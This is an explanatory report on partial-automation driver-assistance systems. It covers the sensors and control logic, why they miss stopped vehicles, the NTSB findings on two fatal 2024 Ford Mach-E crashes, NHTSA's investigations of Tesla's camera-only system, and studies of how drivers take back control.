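# Driver-Assistance Systems Short of Full Autonomy: Failures, Driver Over-Reliance and Regulation

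## What do these systems do, and what is left to the driver?

Driver assistance is any car feature that helps a human drive but leaves that person responsible for the whole trip. Some features only sound a warning. Others steer the car and hold its speed for long stretches, and some models allow this with nobody touching the wheel, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over at any moment. When a system controls steering and speed together under constant human supervision, engineers call it partial automation, or Level 2. An automated driving system does the whole driving task, including watching the road, at least on certain roads or in certain weather. The best-known example is the driverless taxis that Waymo runs in several American cities.

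Two US agencies deal with these cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, writes safety rules for new vehicles and can order recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and can only recommend changes. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in 2024 in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E, steering itself along a highway, hit stopped cars. Three people died. The NTSB asked NHTSA for several new rules and repeated an earlier request, but NHTSA does not have to grant any of them. The investigators also documented the Ford's sensors and software closely, so the Mach-E is a good example of how such a car works.

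### The four features

Adaptive cruise control accelerates and brakes, while the driver does all the steering. The driver sets a speed and a following distance. On an empty road the car holds the set speed. When it comes up behind a slower vehicle, it eases off or brakes to keep its distance, and when the way clears it accelerates back to the set speed.

Two other features do steer, and buyers easily confuse them. Lane-keeping assist acts only when the car starts to drift out of its lane without a turn signal, nudging it back with a small steering correction or light braking. Lane centering steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of the lane, including on curves. If the driver lets go of the wheel, a car with only lane-keeping assist will wander from one line towards the other, while a car with lane centering will follow the road, at least for a while.

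Automatic emergency braking acts only when a collision looks imminent. On the Mach-E, a forward collision warning first sounds a chime and shows a message on the instrument panel. The system then brakes if the driver does nothing, or adds force if the driver brakes too weakly. Radar data alone can trigger the warning when the object ahead is moving, but automatic braking requires a confident match between radar and camera data because braking hard for a nonexistent hazard is also dangerous.

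Emergency braking is not automation in the technical sense, although it sounds like the most automatic of the four systems. In *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, Mueller reserves the word "automation" for systems that do some of the driving on a sustained basis. Emergency braking is a backup that steps in for a second or two and then returns control to the driver. Lane-keeping assist is also a backup. Adaptive cruise control and lane centering are conveniences that take over work the driver would otherwise do all the time, to make driving less tiring. Ford warns in its manual that its adaptive cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system."

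Buyers tend to get the conveniences and the backups in one package under one brand name, which blurs the distinction, but a car can run one without the other. A Mach-E driver can switch off emergency braking until the next time the car is started, and the NTSB found that this does not affect whether the car will steer itself on the highway.

A car has partial automation, or Level 2, when adaptive cruise control and lane centering run at the same time, controlling both its speed and its steering.

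### One turn of the control loop

While partial automation is on, the car repeats a short cycle many times a second, starting by measuring its surroundings. The Mach-E has a mid-range radar in the middle of the front bumper, short-range radars at the four corners, and a camera behind the top of the windshield. Radar sends out radio waves and uses their echoes to measure the distance to an object and how fast the gap is closing, but it gives only a rough idea of what the object is. The camera is better at identifying lane lines, vehicles and speed limit signs. Satellite positioning and a detailed map add the shape of the road. Carmakers differ on how much of this they need, and Tesla relies on cameras without radar.

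Software then combines the measurements, a step called sensor fusion, to find the lane lines and how far the car is from the middle of the lane. It also identifies the lead vehicle, meaning the nearest one in the car's own path. This is harder on a curve, where the vehicle straight ahead may be in the next lane.

Next comes the calculation. For steering, the software works out the small correction that will bring the car back towards the centre of the lane. For speed, a textbook version of the rule is

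*a* = *k*₁(*d* − *vT*) + *k*₂(*u* − *v*)

where *a* is the acceleration to apply, *d* the gap to the lead vehicle, *v* the car's own speed, *u* the lead vehicle's speed, and *T* the time gap that the driver has chosen, often between one and two seconds. The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ set how sharply the car reacts. The first term speeds the car up when the gap is longer than it needs to be and slows it when the gap is too short. The second term slows it when the vehicle ahead is going slower. With no lead vehicle, the car simply returns to the set speed. Production systems are more elaborate, and carmakers keep the details to themselves, but this is the core of the idea.

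Finally, an electric motor turns the steering, the engine or drive motor gives more or less power, and the brakes come on if reducing power is not enough. Then the sensors measure again.

A driver-assistance system has much more time to respond to slower traffic than to a stopped vehicle. If a car at 70 mph approaches a truck doing 60 mph, 300 feet ahead, the gap closes at about 15 feet a second, and the system has some 20 seconds to slow the car gently. If the truck is standing still, the gap closes at over 100 feet a second, and the system has under three seconds. The sensors are also known to have trouble with stationary vehicles.

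### The levels, and the line between 2 and 3

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, and NHTSA uses them in all its publications and regulatory actions.

| Level | What the system does while it is on | Who watches the road and responds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment | The driver | Automatic emergency braking |
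| 1 | Steers or controls speed, not both | The driver | Adaptive cruise control by itself |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver | Ford BlueCruise |
| 3 | All the driving, in set conditions | The system; the driver must take over on request | Mercedes-Benz, from the 2024 model year |
| 4 | All the driving, in set conditions, with no driver on call | The system | Waymo's taxis |
| 5 | All the driving, anywhere | The system | None exists |

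The most important step is from Level 2 to Level 3. Up to Level 2, the driver must detect and respond to hazards, however much of the steering and braking the car is doing. From Level 3, the system does this while it is engaged. When a Level 3 car reaches the limits of its operating domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for), it must alert the driver to take over. Until then, the driver may attend to something else.

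Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, explains in his guide *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that a Level 2 system need not warn of a problem, and that the driver is supposed to notice it and intervene. The driver therefore has to watch for both hazards on the road, such as a pedestrian or a stopped truck, and failures of the system itself. The only sign of a failure may be that the car keeps the same speed when it should be slowing down.

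The driver is also responsible for choosing the speed and judging the surroundings. The Mach-E has an optional cruise control mode that reads speed limits from signs and the map, but a driver can leave it off or set it to run up to 20 mph over the limit. A work zone does not by itself stop the Mach-E from steering hands-free, and if the lanes stay open and full width, a lower speed limit does not change how the car drives unless that cruise control mode is on.

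The levels record who is responsible for what, not how capable a system is. Koopman argues that a system is Level 2 because its manufacturer states that a human supervisor is responsible for safety. On that view, an advanced Level 2 car might drive just as a robotaxi does and remain Level 2. A robotaxi prototype being tested with an employee behind the wheel looks much the same from the outside as a private car on Level 2, since in both a person watches the automation and steps in when it goes wrong. The difference is what the company intends and declares. That declaration has considerable legal weight because many US state laws on automated vehicles apply only from Level 3 upwards.

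A driver-assistance system can handle more situations than a system with a higher automation level, as two Mercedes-Benz products show. Mercedes was the first company to offer American consumers a Level 3 system, which worked only on certain freeways at up to 40 mph. Its newer MB.Drive Assist Pro is driver assistance that a human must supervise throughout, but it drives from point to point through cities. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reported that Mercedes planned to open it to early users in selected California cities in December 2026.

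### Hands-on, hands-free and eyes-off

Level 2 systems differ in whether the driver must keep hands on the steering wheel. A hands-on system warns the driver when it detects no pressure on the wheel. A hands-free system lets the driver let go, and usually uses a camera to check that the driver's eyes are on the road. The driver has the same responsibility with both.

Ford's BlueCruise has a hands-free mode and a hands-required mode, which had different rules on the 2022 Mach-E. To start either mode, the car had to be near the middle of a lane with visible lines on both sides, and the driver had to be looking ahead and applying some force to the wheel. Hands-free driving was possible only up to 80 mph and only on what Ford calls Blue Zones, stretches of limited-access highway that a mapping company had surveyed in detail. If the driver pressed the accelerator and went faster, the car switched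 to the hands-required mode, which worked up to 113 mph and was not limited to approved roads. In that mode, the first alert came 15 seconds after the driver's hands left the wheel.

The driver has to keep track of which mode is on, and it can change often. Ford's data from the San Antonio car covers about ten minutes of the trip, ending about five and a half minutes before the crash. In that time the car switched several times between manual driving, adaptive cruise control and BlueCruise. Twice it went from hands-free to hands-required and displayed a message to take the wheel, and both times the driver did so within two seconds. The instrument panel shows different icons for the hands-free and hands-required modes. Hands-free driving also requires a subscription. If it lapses, the owner keeps cruise control and lane centering, which makes the car a hands-on Level 2 vehicle. Ford states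 in its manual that the system "does not relieve you of your responsibility" to drive with care.

General Motors sells a hands-free system called Super Cruise, which likewise combines steering with acceleration and braking. In August 2026 the company set out plans for "eyes-off" highway driving from 2028, beginning with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Market to Reach USD 229.00 Billion by 2035* (2026), a press release from the market-research firm DataM Intelligence. Eyes-off driving is a much bigger change than hands-free driving because the system must monitor the road while the driver looks away, which requires at least Level 3 automation.

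Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) covers more kinds of driving than Ford's system did in 2022. It makes turns, responds to traffic lights and follows a route on city streets as well as highways. People in the industry sometimes call such systems "Level 2+", an informal label that SAE does not use and that does not change who is responsible. Tesla sold the product for years as Full Self-Driving Capability before adding "Supervised" to the name in 2024, and it was a Level 2 system under both names.

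### How common they are

The best American figures on how common these systems are come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers voluntarily pool data with NHTSA. A nonprofit, MITRE, analyzes the data. Its *2024 Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) draws on about 98 million vehicles from makers with roughly 80% of the US market. Among 2023 models, according to figures reprinted in Collision Repair Mag, 86% had lane-keeping assist, 68% adaptive cruise control and 54% lane centering. Only 34% had what PARTS calls active driving assistance, meaning Level 2. Counting cars with lane centering overstates how many offered partial automation that year, presumably because some lacked a cruise control that worked with it.

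PARTS published a new count in November 2026, covering about 139 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2025. According to a press release from DataM Intelligence, 50% of 2025 models had Level 2 and more than 99% had emergency braking. DataM Intelligence sells market forecasts, but these figures come from PARTS, and NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* lists the new report among the partnership's publications. Some of the increase in the Level 2 share from 34% to 50% may reflect a change in which carmakers supplied data, since the mix varies from study to study. DataM Intelligence also cites an International Energy Agency estimate that about half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had Level 2.

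Automatic emergency braking became nearly universal in the United States before any rule required it. Twenty carmakers had promised to make it standard, and the IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have met the last part of that promise, which covered heavier pickups and vans of up to 10,000 pounds. In 2024 NHTSA adopted a binding and more demanding requirement with a deadline of September 2029, which it now wants to postpone to 2031.

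Drivers don't always have these features switched on. Mueller cites observations of more than 2,000 cars that came into dealerships in 2023. Emergency braking was on in 93% of them. Of the cars that had both lane departure warning and the feature that steers the car back into its lane, 76% had both switched on.

New cars also replace old ones slowly. The average American passenger vehicle is 12.5 years old, according to the National Safety Council, which expects only 24% of registered vehicles to have adaptive cruise control with lane centering by 2029.

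## Why do they miss stopped vehicles and blocked views?

On February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E steering itself along Interstate 10 in San Antonio ran into a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane. The road was straight, dry and lit, but the Ford was going nearly 75 mph and did not brake. Eight days later another Mach-E had a similar crash on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The NTSB found no mechanical fault in either car. Ford told the agency it would not expect the current generation of radar-and-camera systems, at highway speed and at night, to be confident enough to brake for a stationary vehicle.

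### A stopped car among signs and bridges

Radar is very good at finding moving vehicles. An echo from something that the car is closing on comes back at a slightly higher frequency, and the shift is

Δ*f* = 2*vf* / *c*

where *v* is the closing speed, *f* the frequency sent out and *c* the speed of light. Most car radars work near 77 gigahertz. If a car at 72 mph comes up behind a truck doing 50, the closing speed is 22 mph and the shift is about 5,000 hertz. Everything fixed to the ground gives a shift of about 16,500 hertz, so the truck stands out from the scenery at once.

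To a moving car's radar, the echo from a stopped car has the same frequency shift as the echoes from guardrails, overhead signs and bridges. The software has to tell them apart by position, and radar is poor at that. At 300 feet, an error of two degrees puts an object about ten feet to one side, which is most of a lane. Many car radars also measure height badly, so a bridge over the road may appear to be on the road itself. For this reason, according to the NTSB, carmakers may delay or withhold automatic braking for a stationary vehicle when only the radar has detected the vehicle.

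The camera can help distinguish a bridge from a stopped car, but only if the software recognizes the shape. At night, a stopped car a few hundred feet away may be a small dark patch in the picture. Ford's manual warns of limited detection of "vehicles at night without tail lights." Some newer cars also have lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and can detect an object's shape in the dark. The Mach-E and the cars Tesla sells don't have lidar.

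### Braking for nothing

A carmaker has to choose how strong the evidence of an obstacle must be before the car brakes. If the threshold is low, the car brakes for signs and shadows, and if it is high, the car sometimes fails to brake for a real obstacle. Better sensors reduce both errors, but with any given set of sensors, raising the threshold to prevent false alarms also causes more missed hazards.

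Stopped cars are rare on a highway, which makes the choice harder. Suppose that a car passes 10,000 signs, bridges and barriers for every vehicle stopped in its lane, and that the software mistakes one structure in 1,000 for a vehicle. Even if it detects every stopped vehicle, the car will brake for nothing ten times for each time it brakes for a real one. These figures are invented, but any system that watches for a rare event has this problem.

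Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control in Ford's Mach-E does not slow down for a stationary vehicle, which Ford defines as one that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms and the effect of sudden braking on the traffic behind. At long range, it said, "there is a greater probability of an incorrect target selection." Cruise control brakes gently, so it has to start braking at long range. At a comfortable 0.3 g, a car doing 74 mph needs more than 600 feet to stop. The owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph limit.

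Emergency braking can start much later because it brakes about three times as hard. On the Mach-E, it works up to the car's top speed, according to the manual. But it needs the software's highest confidence rating, 5 on a scale from 0 to 5.

There is a case for having the car brake only on strong evidence of an obstacle. If it misses a stopped vehicle, the driver is supposed to be watching and can still brake. If it brakes hard for nothing at 70 mph, the driver behind gets no warning. This reasoning holds only while the driver is watching, and neither driver in the Ford crashes was. One was glancing at a navigation screen, and the other was probably using a phone.

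Tesla owners have often experienced the opposite error, which they call phantom braking. From February 2022 to June 2026, NHTSA investigated 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers about 25,900 incidents, most of which owners had reported to Tesla. Typically, a car traveling at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds with nothing in the lane ahead. Many owners described sunny days with shadows on the road. Some of the behavior in Tesla's data also coincided with the company's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, so false alarms continued after Tesla removed radar.

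Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case without action, citing the low hazard, but said this was not a finding that no defect existed.

That record suggests that a brief false slowdown does less harm than Ford feared. It is weaker evidence about false emergency braking, because the Teslas did not come to a stop and their drivers typically cancelled the slowdown by pressing the accelerator. A car that stops completely on a highway becomes a hazard that other cars have trouble detecting. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reported two US deaths in crashes where a Tesla was stationary in a live lane with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports, so the public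 cannot tell whether a false alarm stopped either car.

### What the two Fords detected

Both Fords were going faster than 65 mph, so their cruise control would not slow for a stopped vehicle. That left the warning and emergency braking, and both drivers had emergency braking switched on.

In San Antonio, nothing blocked the Ford's view of the Honda. The line of sight was 1,300 feet, about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. A woman driving ahead of the Ford had changed lanes quickly to avoid the Honda, by her estimate 5 to 15 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB concluded that her car had not been blocking the Ford's view. The Ford's software never commanded braking. Nobody knows whether the radar, the camera or both failed to detect the Honda, because the module that should have stored their detections recorded nothing. Ford suggested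 that the crash had cut the module's power.

The same module did work in Philadelphia. At 3:16 a.m. a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of a work zone, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had pulled up behind it to help. A Hyundai Genesis swerved around them. The Mach-E followed at about 72 mph, struck the Elantra and drove it into the Prius, killing both men. The module kept the last two seconds:

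| Time before impact | Distance to the Elantra | Lead vehicle in the Ford's data |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 seconds | About 209 feet | A moving vehicle 233 feet ahead and 15 feet to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 seconds | About 167 to 63 feet | None |
| 0.4 seconds | 49 feet | A stationary vehicle, confidence 0 |
| 0.2 seconds | 26 feet | A stationary vehicle, confidence 0 |

The moving vehicle was most likely the Genesis, already in the next lane. For the next full second, the Ford's data showed no lead vehicle, although the Elantra was straight ahead and well within sensor range. When a stationary vehicle finally appeared in the data, the camera still had not identified a threat, so the NTSB thinks the radar detected it. The software requested a collision warning in the last fifth of a second but never requested braking.

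By the time the Elantra appeared in the data, 49 feet away, the confidence rule hardly mattered. Even if the Ford had started braking at that moment, it would still have hit the Elantra at about 65 mph. The software had failed earlier, when it found nothing in the lane. The Genesis may have been part of the reason. Without it, the Ford would have had a clear view for at least 524 feet, or about five seconds. The NTSB could not determine when the Genesis had moved aside, because the module stores only two seconds of data.

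### How much road a car needs

The distance a car needs to stop is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before the brakes bite and *a* the deceleration. The first term is the road covered during the delay and the second is the road covered while braking. The NTSB assumed a deceleration of 1 g, about the best a car like the Mach-E can manage on a dry, level road, and 0.2 seconds for the brakes to reach full force.

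At 62 mph a car covers 91 feet a second. It travels 18 feet during the delay and another 128 while braking, for a total of 146 feet. From 74 mph the total is about 205 feet, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

Now suppose that a car doing 74 mph starts to brake 146 feet from a stopped vehicle, as if it were doing 62. It uses up 22 feet during the delay and has 124 left. The speed at impact follows from

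*v*ᵢ² = *v*² − 2*a* × (124 feet)

and comes to about 42 mph. The NTSB's figure is about 39 mph. It did not set out its working, but allowing for some braking while the force builds up brings the result down to about 38, so the two figures are compatible. In either case the car sheds only some 32 to 35 mph over a distance in which the slower car would have stopped completely.

Even so, braking late can make a crash much less severe. The NTSB cites a 2020 study by Doecke and colleagues of American crash data, in which the chance of a serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph.

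By the same formula, the sensors must reliably recognize a stopped car from about 81 feet away at 45 mph, the limit in the Philadelphia work zone. The distance grows to about 237 feet at 80 mph, the top speed for hands-free BlueCruise, and about 460 feet at 113 mph, the top speed for the hands-on mode. On a wet road with half the grip, the braking part of each distance doubles. Ford set those top speeds without emergency braking that could be relied on at them. The NTSB asked the Department of Transportation to write guidelines that would tie a system's maximum speed to what the whole system can do. The NTSB summary of the Philadelphia crash also lists among the contributing causes how Ford had combined BlueCruise with its speed-limit feature, which allowed the car to speed through a work zone.

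### What the tests ask for

The 2022 Mach-E did well in the crash-prevention tests run at the time by NHTSA, the IIHS and the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP). All three included tests of an approach to a stopped vehicle, but none were run at close to the speed of the two crashes.

| Test or crash | Speed towards the stopped vehicle |
|---|---|
| NHTSA ratings for the 2022 Mach-E, automatic braking | Up to 25 mph |
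| NHTSA ratings for the 2022 Mach-E, warning | Up to 45 mph |
| IIHS, when the car was new | Up to 25 mph |
| IIHS, protocol of April 2025 | Up to 43 mph |
| Euro NCAP | Up to 50 mph |
| FMVSS 127, car must avoid a collision | Up to 62 mph |
| FMVSS 127, brakes must come on | Up to 90 mph |
| Philadelphia crash | 72 mph |
| San Antonio crash | 75 mph |

Euro NCAP has also added "cut-out" tests, in which the vehicle in front swerves away and reveals another, as the Genesis may have done. The tests go up to 56 mph, and the revealed vehicle is moving. Euro NCAP has not run them on a Mach-E.

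The emergency-braking rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, is much tougher than any of the ratings. It is due to bind carmakers from 2029 unless NHTSA postpones it. A car must avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, even in the dark with only its low beams on, and must avoid pedestrians at up to 45 mph. The NTSB notes that if the Philadelphia car had met the standard and kept to the work-zone limit, it would have had to stop short of the Elantra.

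Between 62 and 90 mph, the rule requires only that the brakes come on before impact. NHTSA did not specify how early, or how much speed the car must lose, so a car that braked in the last tenth of a second would seem to comply. The calculation that gave 39 mph at impact assumes that a car that can stop from 62 mph will start braking at the same distance when it is going faster. That is plausible, since the sensors are the same, but the standard doesn't require it. Both 2024 crashes happened in this upper range, which includes the usual speeds on fast American highways.

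### Trucks across the road

In every test for collisions with other vehicles, the car approaches the other vehicle from behind while that vehicle is stopped, moving more slowly or braking. None of the tests includes a truck crossing the road, a situation that has killed Tesla drivers.

On March 1, 2019, in Delray Beach, Florida, a truck pulling a semitrailer pulled out of a driveway to cross a highway. A Tesla Model 3 was approaching at nearly 70 mph on Autopilot, the company's older partial automation. The car went under the side of the trailer without braking, and the Tesla's driver died. The NTSB concluded in 2020 that the car's camera system had not consistently detected and tracked the truck. The first fatal crash with partial automation that the NTSB investigated, in Williston, Florida, in 2016, was very similar.

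A crossing truck is hard for both radar and cameras to recognize. Because it moves at right angles to the car, its radar echo has almost the same frequency shift as a road sign's. The trailer sits high above the road, so it can resemble a bridge to a radar in the front bumper. The camera captures the trailer's long, blank side, but driver-assistance software of that period mostly looked for the backs of vehicles, with their lights and license plates.

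Tesla has since replaced both the sensors and the software, so the 2019 crash is weak evidence of how its current cars handle a crossing truck. The vehicle tests in FMVSS 127 will not show how any carmaker's cars handle one either, because they use the same three rear-end situations.

### When the cameras cannot see

Tesla's system no longer uses radar, so it cannot detect obstacles when its cameras are blinded. Low sun can drive every pixel in part of the image sensor to its maximum, which turns that part of the picture white and hides whatever is there. Fog and dust scatter light on its way to the lens, so distant objects fade into the background. Radar waves pass through fog and dust with little loss.

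If the cameras' view is blocked, the software may treat the road as empty. When Tesla switched to using only cameras, it added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which checks whether the cameras can still see well enough and alerts the driver if they cannot. If the check is too sensitive, it bothers drivers with alerts in ordinary sunshine, but if it is not sensitive enough, it alerts them too late.

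NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in October 2024, after four crashes of cars using it. By March 2026, when NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that can lead to a recall, the count had reached nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes investigators reviewed, common conditions such as glare or airborne dust had impaired the cameras, and the system had either failed to detect the problem or given no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to investigators revealed more crashes like these, and in each one the software had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

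The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA the following June and began work on an improved check the next day. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The agency also suspected that it was not seeing every crash, because Tesla had described gaps in its data and labeling that kept the company from identifying crashes consistently.

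The upgraded case covers an estimated 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million, and NHTSA is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that "direct photon counting" eliminates the loss of vision in glare. The phrase seems to mean that the software works from the image sensor's raw readings, before processing turns them into a picture. That could well recover detail that processing discards. But it cannot recover light that fog or dust has scattered before it reaches the lens, so it would not fully address NHTSA's concern even if it worked perfectly in glare.

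In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It requested everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us," which investigators consider particularly relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of using cameras alone, though they did not describe its contents. NHTSA also asked why, in 2024, Tesla changed the alert for degraded vision from red to yellow and removed the chime.

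NHTSA also asked Tesla for every change since April 2023 meant to reduce phantom braking (false braking) in poor visibility, and how each change affected missed detections. If Tesla reduced false braking by raising the threshold for braking, its cars could have missed some vehicles as a result. Nothing public shows yet whether that happened.

The NHTSA letter also quotes what Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, have told customers. Replying to a post about trouble in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions." Tesla wrote that the system could drive in whiteout conditions. NHTSA asked whether such statements were accurate and whether they implied more capability than the system has.

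Tesla has said little in public about the inquiry. TTNews' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, said in March that the company had not immediately responded to a request for comment. Tesla's answers to the July questions were due on August 12, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave it until September 23 to answer eight of them, including those about "Radar Saves Us," photon counting and false braking. No related recall had become public by early December 2026.

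## What happens when they switch off or steer wrongly?

Partial automation can also fail on an open road. Lane centering relies on lane lines, and where they fade or split it may stop steering or steer the wrong way. Engineers call it a disengagement when a system stops controlling the car, whether the software or the driver ends it, and a takeover when the driver resumes control. Some disengagements come with a loud alert and others with hardly any sign. Drivers have the most trouble when the system stays on and steers or accelerates the car into danger.

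### Alerts, quiet dropouts and silent failures

| What the system does | Usual triggers | What the driver sees and hears |
|---|---|---|
| Hands back control with an alert | The end of the operating domain, a blocked camera or radar, a driver who has ignored reminders | A message on the instrument panel, usually with a chime, sometimes with a vibrating seat or wheel |
| Drops out quietly | Faded lane lines, a sharp curve, the driver's own touch on the wheel or brake | An icon that changes color or disappears, often without a sound |
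| Stays on and does the wrong thing | A lane split, a misread traffic light, an undetected obstacle | The normal display |

Alerts work better when they don't depend on the driver's eyes. *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021), a doctoral thesis on vibrating alerts, reviews an experiment that compared displays, sounds and vibrations. Drivers did best with all three together and worst with a display alone. A driver looking at a phone won't see the instrument panel. Timing also matters, since an alert can come a few seconds before the system switches off or at the same moment.

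Lane centering is prone to switching off with little notice because it depends on detecting lane lines. Worn paint, a wet road at night or a junction can interrupt this detection for a few seconds. On some cars the steering assistance then goes into standby and resumes when the lines are detected again, with only a small icon to show the change.

Sharp curves cause dropouts for a different reason. To follow a curve of radius *r* at speed *v*, a car needs a sideways acceleration of

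*a* = *v*² / *r*

and carmakers limit how hard the system may steer. Suppose the limit is 0.25 g. At 70 mph, lane centering can then follow a curve with a radius of about 1,300 feet or more, while at 50 mph it can manage one of about 670 feet. A system that took a bend smoothly in slow traffic may give up on the same bend when the road is clear. It may also do so partway round, when the car is already turning and the driver has little time.

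In 2020 the American Automobile Association (AAA) published road tests of five cars with partial automation. Over about 4,000 miles, its testers encountered a problem every eight miles on average. Nearly three quarters of the problems involved the car's position in its lane, and the systems often disengaged with little notice. The cars were 2019 and 2020 models, so the rate is not a guide to how newer cars perform.

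Researchers call it a silent failure when a system stays on, misses a hazard or plans a path that conflicts with it, and gives no alert. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes silent failures as probably more common than failures with an alert in Level 2 cars, but gives no count. Counting them would be hard because an alert leaves an entry in the car's data, while a failure that the software never detected may go unrecorded unless a crash or a complaint draws attention to it.

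### When only half the system switches off

A driver can switch off part of the system without meaning to. On many Teslas, turning the steering wheel firmly cancels lane centering but leaves adaptive cruise control running, while pressing the brake cancels both. Other makes differ. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), which uses takeovers recorded on public roads, notes that braking commonly ends the speed control. Pressing the accelerator may end it or only override it briefly, depending on the car. The driver can also end it with a button or stalk, without moving the pedals or wheel.

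These differences lead to mode confusion, in which the driver is wrong about which functions are on. Suppose a driver steers around a piece of tire on the highway. This cancels lane centering, but cruise control still holds 70 mph, so the car feels the same as before and the driver lets go of the wheel. If the car is pointing one degree away from the direction of the lane, it moves sideways at about 1.8 feet a second. With three feet of space on each side, it crosses the line in under two seconds.

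Pressing the accelerator can cause a similar mistake. Cruise control typically does not brake while the driver's foot is on the pedal, so a driver who rests a foot there to go a little faster also becomes responsible for slowing down. In a much more extreme case in Texas, a Tesla Model 3 ran into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which "overrode" Autopilot. The finding establishes that the driver's input controlled the car's speed, but does not by itself explain why the driver pressed the pedal.

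Crashes from mode confusion are hard to count because a car's data can show which functions were on, but not which ones the driver believed were on.

### How long a takeover takes

A takeover has five steps. The driver notices that something is wrong, looks at the road, works out what is happening, brakes or steers, and then brings the car back to a safe speed and position. An alert mainly shortens the first step, and a driver who is already watching the road can skip the second. Working out what is happening may still take time, because a car that moves left might be following a curve, avoiding something or steering wrongly.

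Laboratory studies usually measure takeover time from an alert until the driver resumes control, and the results depend heavily on the conditions. Wang and Zhou cite Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, which measured how takeover time changes with the time available, the driver's other activities, the type of alert and the urgency of the situation. They also cite a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton, in which drivers who faced no emergency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control.

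At 70 mph a car travels about 195 feet in 1.9 seconds and half a mile in 25.7 seconds. A driver who took 1.9 seconds to take over and then braked as hard as the NTSB assumed for the Ford crashes would need about 380 feet to stop. The slowest drivers in that study were under no pressure and would presumably have hurried if they had seen a stopped truck. Still, most takeover times are short and a few are very long, so an average is a poor guide to the drivers most likely to crash.

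Wang and Zhou recorded 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers and studied 6,206 in which the car had been keeping its lane or following another vehicle. They left out takeovers for planned turns, lane changes and red lights. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off in 65.6% of cases, typically by less than a tenth of a second. This is consistent with drivers usually ending the automation themselves by braking or steering, rather than waiting for it to shut down.

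The danger often kept growing after drivers took over. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. They measured time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the vehicle ahead if both kept their speeds. In 78.5% of the takeovers, the lowest time to collision in the five seconds after the switch-off was below the lowest in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

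A falling time to collision does not prove that the driver reacted badly. If *s* is the gap and *c* the closing speed, time to collision starts to rise only when the driver brakes hard enough to reduce the closing speed at a rate above

*c*² / *s*

which is 9 feet per second squared in the example. Avoiding a crash takes only half that rate. A driver who brakes steadily at 6 would stop closing with 25 feet to spare, although time to collision would fall at first. The 78.5% therefore includes many ordinary, successful takeovers. The more worrying cases are among the 323 in which the researchers, reviewing video of the most critical events, saw the car closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In 40% of these, time to collision fell below two seconds after the takeover. In about 30%, the vehicle visible in the video was missing from the recorded data on the vehicle ahead, appeared there late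 or did not match.

The drivers in this study may not be typical. Their cars were fitted with openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners install themselves, and people who do so may know the limits of automation better than most. Openpilot was driving in about a third of the clips, and the cars' factory systems were driving in the rest. The recordings also cannot show when a driver first noticed a problem. Similarly, an experiment that begins with an alert reveals little about failures that occur without one.

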